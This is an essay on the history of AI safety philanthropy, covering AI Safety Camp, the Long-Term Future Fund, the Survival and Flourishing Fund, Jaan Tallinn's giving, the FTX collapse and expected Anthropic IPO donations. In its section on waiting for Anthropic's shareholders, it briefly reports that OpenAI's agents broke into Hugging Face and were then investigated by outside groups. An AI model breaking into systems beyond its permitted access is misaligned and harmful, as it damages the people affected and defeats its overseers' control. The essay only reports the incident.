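A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' appeal for money, thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. Colleagues had told this person that the camp used to be good, but that was little evidence of its current quality. Other critics pointed to the small number of papers and to Ellen's promotion of arguments that controlling advanced AI is impossible, which one AI safety researcher had compared to crankery. Austin Chen of Manifund reported that Habryka also thought the camps had got worse. Chen gave a small amount but hesitated to give more because he disliked the projects on pausing AI.

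An alumnus at Apollo replied that four of the six people on their team had attended a camp, and that the camp had succeeded for years with Ellen involved. Linsefors explained that she and Ellen chose projects separately and that most were hers. She accepted almost any project with a reasonable plan, because she thought nobody yet knew what would solve alignment. This policy suits people who can judge a plan for themselves, which beginners often can't. One participant told her they would have learned more by doing something else.

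The funders were more willing to support projects that started at the camp than the camp itself. According to the organisers' list, these projects later raised about $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its speculators gave about $715,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $179,000, together nearly two-thirds of the total. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $135,000 and $184,000 for two of the projects, but nothing for the camp in the same round. A recommender can evaluate a project's leader, topic and result, while the camp can claim only part of the credit for each project.

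### Cheaper projects and closures

An unconference is a meeting where the participants set the programme. After paying for the one in Montreal, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $10,000 to the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, which grew out of the ninth camp. Such events are easier to fund than a forum or a yearly camp, because the donor pays once and can easily check whether the event happened.

The EA Hotel in Blackpool, by contrast, needed money every month. One typical grant from the Long-Term Future Fund could have paid for four people to live there for a year, but the fund turned the hotel down. The hotel's donors had to trust its founder to choose the guests, whereas funders of individuals choose whom they support.

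RAISE, which was developing an online course in AI safety, stopped operating in 2019. Lightcone Infrastructure ran shared offices during 2022 and early 2023, then focused on turning a Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven.

### Why LessWrong had an easier time than the camp

LessWrong had better evidence of its benefits than any of the other projects, but it still lost Open Philanthropy's support. It survived because Tallinn kept funding it, Lighthaven covered most of its own costs, and Lightcone could appeal to many readers, some of them rich. One donor gave $3,000 after working out what would be enough if everyone who used the site did the same.

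AI Safety Camp's former participants are fewer and mostly early in their careers. The organisers asked them for help and raised some money, but not enough to plan a year ahead. The camp probably needed less than a tenth of Lightcone's yearly donations to run comfortably at a modest size, but no single funder would reliably provide that much.

Only Open Philanthropy seems to have gathered systematic evidence before deciding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on its recommenders' opinions, and the camp's organisers had to arrange their own evaluation. If the funders had jointly paid for an independent study of several training programmes, each would have spent little, and Arb would not have had to assess its own client.

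## Where the money came from and what happened when it ran short

AI Safety Camp struggled because it had no dependable funder, and most of the funders in this history themselves relied on one or two donors. Those donors had made their fortunes mainly in technology shares and cryptocurrency, so a bad year in the markets could hurt several of them at once.

### One gift in 2019

Anyone could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, but in February 2019 a single unexpected donation of about $715,000 raised the sum its managers could grant from a little under $500,000 to about $1.2 million. The fund had paid out only about $1.03 million in the two years since its launch. That spring the managers recommended $923,150 in grants, which readers argued over. More than $400,000 of that total depended on the February donation.

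BERI's grant programme and the Survival and Flourishing Fund relied even more heavily on one donor, Jaan Tallinn. He paid for most of BERI's grants and supplied nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money until Dustin Moskovitz joined in 2026.

### Tallinn's fortune

Before he helped to build Skype, Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa. He is also a partner at Ambient Sound Investments, an investment firm, and a former investor director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*. He bought cryptocurrency early and did well from it, as Shapira (2026), a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, mentions in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*

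Tallinn's most valuable investment was in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and he reportedly didn't expect it to make money. He led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which relays reporting by CNBC, Tallinn saw the investment as a way to support a company that put safety first. Estimates of Anthropic's value in that round range from $461 million to $623 million. In November 2026 it went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, at least 2,400 times as much.

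Tallinn's own gain is smaller because several later funding rounds diluted his stake, as he pointed out in *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev. Äripäev put his wealth at €474 million in 2024 and, after the share sale, raised its estimate to about €15.5 billion in *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026). The size of his stake isn't public, and estimates of it differ by billions of euros, so the new figure is rough.

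Some people who worry about AI think Tallinn should never have invested in Anthropic. In an online discussion, one critic told him that the company would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz, and that his investment looked like an endorsement. Tallinn replied that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and had wanted investors who wouldn't push them for profit. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. If AI advances quickly, he has more to give away when safety work needs it most. He admitted that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate, and that he had talked it over with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. But he didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

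The argument about timing is good, but it justifies the 2021 investment only if his money did little to speed up the race between AI companies, which we can't test.

### A pledge tied to the price of ether

Tallinn pledged in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give away at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. He reported the results in yearly posts, including *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

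| Year | Lowest price of ether | Pledge | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | $51 million |

The last column counts "endpoint" grants, which go to the organisations that do the work. But the 2021 figure also includes $1.9 million for funds that pass money on, among them the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2024 he spent another $2 million on administration and software.

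The formula protected Tallinn because it used the year's lowest ether price, so he could have covered the whole pledge, before tax, by selling 20,000 ether on any day of that year. It was less useful to recipients, because nobody could know the amount for certain until the end of December, and a crash lasting a few days could cut the pledge for the whole year. The pledge nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, though the amount was not based on recipients' needs.

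Tallinn beat the pledge in both years, but the recommenders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund sometimes wanted to fund more than there was money for. In the same online discussion, someone asked him why the money was limited when his net worth seemed large enough for bigger grants. He blamed a shortage of cash he could readily spend, and crypto prices. He added that about half of his giving didn't appear on the fund's list of grants. He also thought it was slightly misleading to talk about grants the recommenders "could not make", because the S-process has no fixed cut-off.

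In early 2022 the problem was the opposite. Tallinn mentioned a large charitable project that wasn't in his 2021 figures, explaining that the S-process alone couldn't handle the amount he had to give if the price of ether held. By 2025 he was calling the fund's money "ridiculously contested", which was one reason for the matching pledges. He committed at least $10 million to that year's round before it began, and the recommendations came to more than three times as much.

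Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second outside funder in 2021. The recommenders then had another funder's preferences to consider. But his fortune also came from cryptocurrency, so a crash in that market could affect both funders.

### What Tallinn wants to pay for

Tallinn publishes his priorities, which recommenders try to take into account. He puts the risk of extinction from AI first. According to Shapira's summary, he divides work on this risk into two kinds. "Restrictive" efforts would slow or limit AI development, for example through speed limits on training runs, certificates for large data centres, liability laws and a global off switch. "Constructive" efforts assume that powerful AI may come anyway and try to make it go better. Examples are hardware that shuts itself down under certain conditions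 and research on moral ideas that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well.

The critic of Tallinn's Anthropic investment thought the restrictive proposals were too complicated and would put little pressure on AI companies, and suggested funding local campaigns against new data centres. Tallinn accepted that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one.

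Much of his money goes to the United States. When a reader asked why, he wrote that when he first became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. Another reader asked whether he had a plan for spending his fortune before AI made money irrelevant. He wrote that he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what he should spend it on.

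### The Future Fund and the collapse of FTX

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund launched, much bigger than any of the small vehicles. It gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and Nick Beckstead, the Long-Term Future Fund's first manager, ran it. It planned to grant at least $100 million in its first year, more than five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2022. It also gave many outside people their own budgets for recommending grants, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its speculators.

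This directly addressed the old complaint that nobody had time to vet small projects. With so many people able to approve grants, an unknown applicant was more likely to find someone who understood the idea. It also meant that the older funds were choosing projects in a year when funding was unusually plentiful.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Beckstead and his colleagues had resigned the day before, warning that the Future Fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised.

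The FTX bankruptcy estate could also ask recipients to return money they had already received. By July 2022 BERI had received $100,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum. This was less than 1 per cent of everything BERI had raised, so returning it was manageable. The collapse hurt AI Safety Camp and Lightcone Infrastructure much more. Tallinn helped to pay for Lightcone's settlement, so the collapse also cost a donor who had nothing to do with FTX.

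### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage in 2023

The collapse sent projects looking for money elsewhere while the Long-Term Future Fund was losing a reliable source of its own. Open Philanthropy had been giving it a guaranteed amount. In August 2023 it replaced this with a temporary match, which calebp (the forum name of Caleb Parikh) set out:

- Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for the Long-Term Future Fund and the same for the EA Infrastructure Fund, its sister fund for movement-building.
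- The offer would last six months, provided that the funds kept operating much as before.
- It wouldn't match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field.

The last condition would probably have excluded Tallinn, who had given $22 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy wanted to reward people who had independently concluded that the fund was a good place to give. It didn't want donors to treat the match as a strong endorsement, though it said the funds had often supported valuable projects it hadn't come across.

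In September the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be $450,000 a month short over the next six months, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023). It had granted about $760,000 a month in the year to March, so if it planned to keep up that pace, it had money for only about two-fifths of its grants. The EA Infrastructure Fund's shortfall was larger, at $550,000 a month.

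A fund that is short of money can approve fewer projects, pay less for each one or make people wait. The managers reported unusually good applications and unusually little money, and said they couldn't fund some excellent projects. So the standard for approval must have risen, and some proposals rejected in 2023 would presumably have been funded the year before.

One manager guessed that $100 given immediately was worth about as much as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, once the match had ended. A reader thought these figures implied an implausibly high interest rate and wondered whether any grantee would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months. The manager admitted he was going by gut feeling.

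The second figure is less extreme than it looks, because the match turned a $100 donation into $300 for the fund. Preferring that to an unmatched $350 six months later meant accepting about 14 per cent less money to have it sooner. The first figure is odder, since it implied giving up a much larger share of the money to avoid a shorter wait. The manager may have expected the worst of the shortage to pass by the end of the year, when people give most.

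By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or about $3.3 million with the match, and Linch (2023), another manager, no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. It had filled the $3.5 million match by 21 December, according to an update to calebp's post. At two to one, that required $1.75 million from other donors, for a total of $5.25 million. In four months the fund had raised more than it had been spending every four months before the crisis. But two-thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy while the two organisations were trying to become more separate, and the matching offer had run out.

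Open Philanthropy wasn't short of money. It planned to increase its total giving from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023. But one of its grantmakers wrote that only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants, and that a good project might go unfunded because nobody had had time to look at it. For a few months the largest donor had the money but not the staff, while the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers had found projects they couldn't afford to fund. The match was a sensible way to connect the two. A larger guaranteed grant would have done it faster, but it would have left the fund just as dependent on Open Philanthropy.

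### Waiting for Anthropic's shareholders

Since then the big donors have grown richer, and more may soon join them. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and still had about $21 billion, counting both his personal fortune and their foundation. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation was also turning to other donors because its spending for the couple was nearing the level they wanted.

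Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could far exceed all of this. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company plans to put another 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. It also matches shares donated by its roughly 5,300 employees, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đợt IPO kỷ lục của Anthropic làm dấy lên kỳ vọng*. If 1 per cent of the co-founders' pledge went to the causes in this history, that would be $1.12 billion, more than five times the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended in its general rounds since 2020.

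Most of the money will probably go elsewhere. Global health and animal welfare charities are also seeking money from the new donors. The historian Benjamin Soskis told reporters that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

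Stan also identified a problem that more money won't solve. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its own agents after they broke into the software company Hugging Face. If donors' wealth consists of AI shares, the budget for checking AI companies depends on those companies' share prices, and donors may hesitate to fund work that would lower them. Tallinn is some evidence against the second worry, because he is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and still provided most of the money recommended for PauseAI Global. An employee with most of their savings in one company may find it harder to fund such work.

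Several groups now want to advise these donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has already attracted Moskovitz, has the longest record of running the S-process. Lightcone Commons would suit a donor who wants to choose the evaluators, and the Transformative AI Fund would suit one with less money or less interest in the details. Coefficient Giving has by far the most staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, expects that without a platform like it, new donors will favour safe, well-known organisations, miss small and strange projects, or take years to give anything. He has a financial interest in the platform, but the Long-Term Future Fund's long pause under its first manager makes his worry about delay believable. Donors will have some time to choose an adviser, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

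## How the small funds' grants differed from Open Philanthropy's

Between 2017 and 2021, the small funds chose some different projects from Open Philanthropy and also gave more money to some of the same groups. From 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund mostly funded individuals whom Open Philanthropy could not easily assess. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sent about half of its 2020 money to organisations that Open Philanthropy also supported.

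### What the grant lists allow

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the funder, recipient and amount of each recommendation. The yearly totals are $2.89 million for 2019 (including $1.09 million from Jaan Tallinn that appears only in that round's announcement), $5.43 million for 2020 and $19.4 million for 2021. These totals cover all the causes the fund supported, including some with little connection to AI. For the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 grants, EA Funds gives a total of $488,350, but the twelve grants it lists add up to $552,900, which is the figure in the table below.

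The comparison relies on individual Open Philanthropy grants, so it can't show what share of Open Philanthropy's AI money went to universities or policy institutes. Most of the grants used in the comparison went to recipients that the small funds also supported, which probably makes the funders look more alike than they were.

The table counts several funders' payments to one recipient in a round as a single grant.

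| Round | Recipients | Total | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, August 2018 | 4 | $917,000 | $168,000 | MIRI, $489,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | 21 | $875,000 | $30,000 | CFAR, $150,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2020 | 12 | $553,000 | $36,500 | MIRI and 80,000 Hours, $100,000 each |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, first half of 2020 | 14 | $1.82 million | $110,000 | LessWrong, $430,000 |
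| Survival and Flourishing Fund, second half of 2020 | 21 | $3.61 million | $74,000 | CHAI, $779,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, first half of 2021 | 27 | $9.76 million | $200,000 | CFAR, $1.21 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, second half of 2021 | 17 | $9.61 million | $500,000 | Long-Term Future Fund, $1.42 million |

The Long-Term Future Fund's typical grant shrank by more than four-fifths after a committee replaced Nick Beckstead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants grew over the same years, but in 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for MIRI in a single grant, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in total that year.

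### Individuals, universities and institutes

The next table sorts the money by the recipient named on the list and gives percentages of each total.

| Recipient | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named individuals | 71 | 1 | 0 |
| University groups | 0 | 22 | 19 |
| CFAR and LessWrong | 17 | 13 | 16 |
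| Policy institutes | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Other pooled funds | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Other organisations | 11 | 61 | 35 |

The 71 per cent is slightly too high, because a few of those people were collecting money for a group. Anthony Aguirre's $70,000, for example, was for the forecasting site Metaculus. The fund also supported some academic work, even though universities received nothing. EA Funds lists $50,000 for Lucius Caviola, who was starting a two-year postdoc at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism, but the fund paid him rather than Harvard.

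Some of the people the Long-Term Future Fund supported had very little track record for an outsider to assess. In April 2020 it gave $40,000 to Tushant Jha, who wanted to visit several research groups while working on AI and long-term strategy. An Oxford programme had accepted Jha, but immigration delays got in the way. Oliver Habryka, noting that Jha had published little, relied on strong references and a few conversations. The same round included $7,700 for Sofia Jativa Vega, a neuroscientist who wanted to develop a project with an Oxford researcher, and $10,000 for Vincent Luczkow, a master's student at the AI institute Mila in Montreal, where a student might live on $18,000 to $21,500 a year.

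The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays charities, made almost no grants like these itself, but in 2021 it recommended $2.09 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, which could make them. The first $675,000 of this equalled more than two-thirds of the $982,469 in grants that Bergal and colleagues reported for July 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also started to back policy institutes heavily that year. Alpenglow, later called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received $1.9 million over the two rounds.

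### Several judgments of MIRI

MIRI received money from all of these funders except the lottery winners, so its grants are the best evidence of whether they judged the same organisation differently. The table gives the known amounts for MIRI itself, excluding money it accepted for projects it hosts. The list of BERI's grants ends in April 2018, so later ones may be missing.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund | BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
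|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | – | – |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | – | $200,000 |
| 2018 | $150,000 for career changers | $528,994 | – |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $50,000 | – |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $100,000 | $883,000 |

Open Philanthropy started out as the most sceptical of them. MIRI's main line of work at the time, called agent foundations, was mathematical research on how to design a reasoning system that people could rely on completely. One of its problems was how a computer should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to prove. In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated this work as follows:

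1. MIRI chose five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy asked for work that was mostly by newer staff, so that it could judge what an additional researcher would contribute.
2. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. The fifth result wasn't written up yet, so MIRI's staff presented it in person.
3. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.
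4. The advisers and decision-makers met for a day to compare their impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically serious but unimpressive, although one paper was a clear exception. The advisers thought the total output was about what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

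MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without a lot more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work, but Open Philanthropy still lacked a good reason to believe in that work.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead because its judgment might be wrong, because MIRI had been among the first to explain the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and partly to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken. MIRI (2016) described the grant as the largest it had received.

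A year later, a well-regarded machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's "logical induction" result, which had been unpublished in 2016. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall but now saw a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It increased its support to $3.75 million over three years and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy used a different method for its next two large grants. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and that a committee's combined judgments determined the amount. It gave the same explanation for the $7.7 million grant in 2020. Neither page describes a new review of the research. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the rest of the previous one would cover about 60 per cent of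 its budget for two years. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, contributed $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund made its largest grant to MIRI in August 2018, when Beckstead ran the fund alone. The grant was $488,994, more than half of the round and almost the same amount as Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, for which Beckstead had been the main investigator. Because he had already weighed the same reservations, the 2018 grant is little evidence of whether an independent evaluator would have agreed with him.

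The committee that replaced him gave less. In 2019 Habryka praised MIRI but thought it already had solid funding. In April 2020 Helen Toner wrote that MIRI was hard to evaluate because its work didn't fit an existing discipline and much of it was secret. She recommended $100,000 because of its track record, some good new hires and a paper accepted by a leading philosophy journal. Toner and Open Philanthropy both gave weight to approval from outside MIRI's circle.

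MIRI was the second-largest recipient in both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2020 rounds and received 16 per cent of the year's money, but the fund's list of grants does not include reasons for them.

Open Philanthropy published the harshest assessment of MIRI but still gave it over eight times as much as the small funds combined. Unlike them, it could afford to bet millions on research it thought would probably fail. The small funds' $983,000 in 2020 would have paid for only about 13 per cent of MIRI's budget for a year.

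### Why the choices differed

The work of assessing a small grant explains much of the difference between Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy made some small grants to groups it knew. In June 2018 it gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years as a discretionary grant, a type that needed less approval. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records another $50,000. Open Philanthropy could also fund individuals if someone else chose them. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* describes $150,000 for stipends and guidance to help programmers leave their jobs and move into AI safety. This would have paid for five typical Long-Term Future Fund grants, but MIRI would choose the recipients.

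Grant size doesn't explain why the Survival and Flourishing Fund differed from Open Philanthropy. By the second half of 2021, its median recipient got as much as Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, and it was recommending several grants of around $1 million.

Concern about reputation also affected the size and timing of Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI, though it didn't prevent it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers dismiss the problem or avoid working on it. It also feared that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field. By 2017 it had made several more and worried less. Tallinn's recommenders were willing to fund unconventional groups. They recommended $103,000 in 2021 for the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on cryonics,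 and $482,000 in 2022 for Pronatalist.org. A foundation with more public exposure might avoid such grants, but Open Philanthropy may never have considered them.

Differences of opinion about research are easier to document. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the most promising safety work would probably happen close to the development of the most capable systems, for example inside the leading AI companies. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund spent $170,000, or 19 per cent of the round, on MIRI, Alex Turner's doctorate (his planned thesis title included the words "Limited Agent Foundations") and three researchers who wanted to clarify basic concepts. But the fund's choices depended on its managers. In April 2020 Adam Gleave, a trial member of the committee, recommended $55,000 for Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to build a test of whether language models can predict people's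 moral judgments. Gleave worried that good results might convince researchers that they had solved a harder problem than they had. The project was much closer to ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers would probably have found it easier to assess.

Personal relationships influenced every funder. Years of informal conversations with MIRI had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to work on AI, and it counted their shared values in MIRI's favour. But it also took precautions, such as preferring papers by newer MIRI staff, partly because older papers might have included work with Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI alone, while the Long-Term Future Fund's committee spent about 80 hours of overhead on about a hundred applications in spring 2019. With so little time, the committee needed to trust people who knew the applicants.

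The Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest grant to support a particular person raises the same problem at a larger scale. In the first half of 2021 it recommended $898,000 from Tallinn for Andrew Critch's work at CHAI. Critch had helped design the S-process and was one of the fund's founding advisers. Recommenders with a conflict of interest had to stand aside, and Tallinn might well have supported Critch without the process. But the list gives only the amount and the purpose, "general support", so an outsider can't tell who argued for the grant or whether anyone objected.

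The Long-Term Future Fund's grants differed from Open Philanthropy's mostly because its managers could, with little effort, assess people they or their contacts knew. The recommenders' tastes seem to matter more for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Concern for its reputation probably explains some of what Open Philanthropy avoided, but this is hard to check from grant lists, which leave out the projects a funder turned down.

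### How independent were the small funds?

In 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $2.83 million, or 52 per cent of its total for the year, to seven recipients that Open Philanthropy also supported at some point: MIRI, CHAI, LessWrong, CFAR, BERI, 80,000 Hours and AI Impacts. The true share is probably higher, because Open Philanthropy had other grantees. By the same measure, only about 23 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 money went to shared recipients, CFAR and MIRI.

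Shared recipients don't prove that one funder copied another, since a good organisation should appeal to several. Extra money can help an organisation that doesn't want to depend on one source. But if Open Philanthropy filled the gaps left by others, a gift to one of these seven was less likely to change what happened than a gift to Jha or Luczkow. The funders sometimes used the same intermediary. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*, Open Philanthropy gave that centre, then at Oxford, $450,000 through BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $270,000 for it the following year, also through BERI.

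The people also overlapped. Habryka, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, was a recommender in the second half of 2021, when that fund received the largest recommendation of the round. The conflict-of-interest rules should have kept him from directing any of that money. The two funds still relied on each other, because Habryka evaluated grants for Tallinn and Tallinn's money supported the Long-Term Future Fund.

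The list supports the judgment of Zvi Mowshowitz, another recommender in that round, that most of the money went to organisations openly identified with effective altruism. About $4.8 million of the $9.6 million went through the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Effective Altruism Foundation. Adding Lightcone Infrastructure, which Mowshowitz also counted, brings the share to 59 per cent. This is a rough check, because some recipients were only using these charities as sponsors. It suggests that recommenders could disagree about details while drawing on the same network for ideas, referees and applicants. Open Philanthropy drew on much of that network too.

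### After 2022

The differences persisted but were no longer mainly about size. The clearest split was over the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.87 million as an "exit grant", enough for about a year of running costs, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund was increasing its support. In 2024 the fund's main round and its Initiative Committee recommended just under $5.1 million for the center and its sister organisation, the Action Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support later shrank too, to $492,000 for the center by 2026, most of it a matching pledge.

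The funders still agreed on more established policy work. Open Philanthropy gave $1.17 million to the Safe AI Forum and $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had become independent of Oxford. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $580,000 for the forum in 2024 and about $1.6 million, more than half of it in matching pledges, for the centre in 2025 and 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for MIRI was erratic. The fund recommended nothing under MIRI's own name from 2021 to 2023, then $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million, listed as a matching pledge, in 2025. The fund's list doesn't show whether MIRI applied in the years when it got nothing.

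Dustin Moskovitz's foundation had stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure by late 2024, when it left that area of work. In the 2026 S-process round, he gave Lightcone $3.01 million, over four-fifths of the total recommended for it. He also gave $674,000 to two research projects that MIRI hosts, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, and $480,000 to PauseAI Global. He may have changed his mind, preferred to support these groups under his own name rather than through a foundation with a staff to protect, or trusted the recommenders on subjects his own staff no longer covered.
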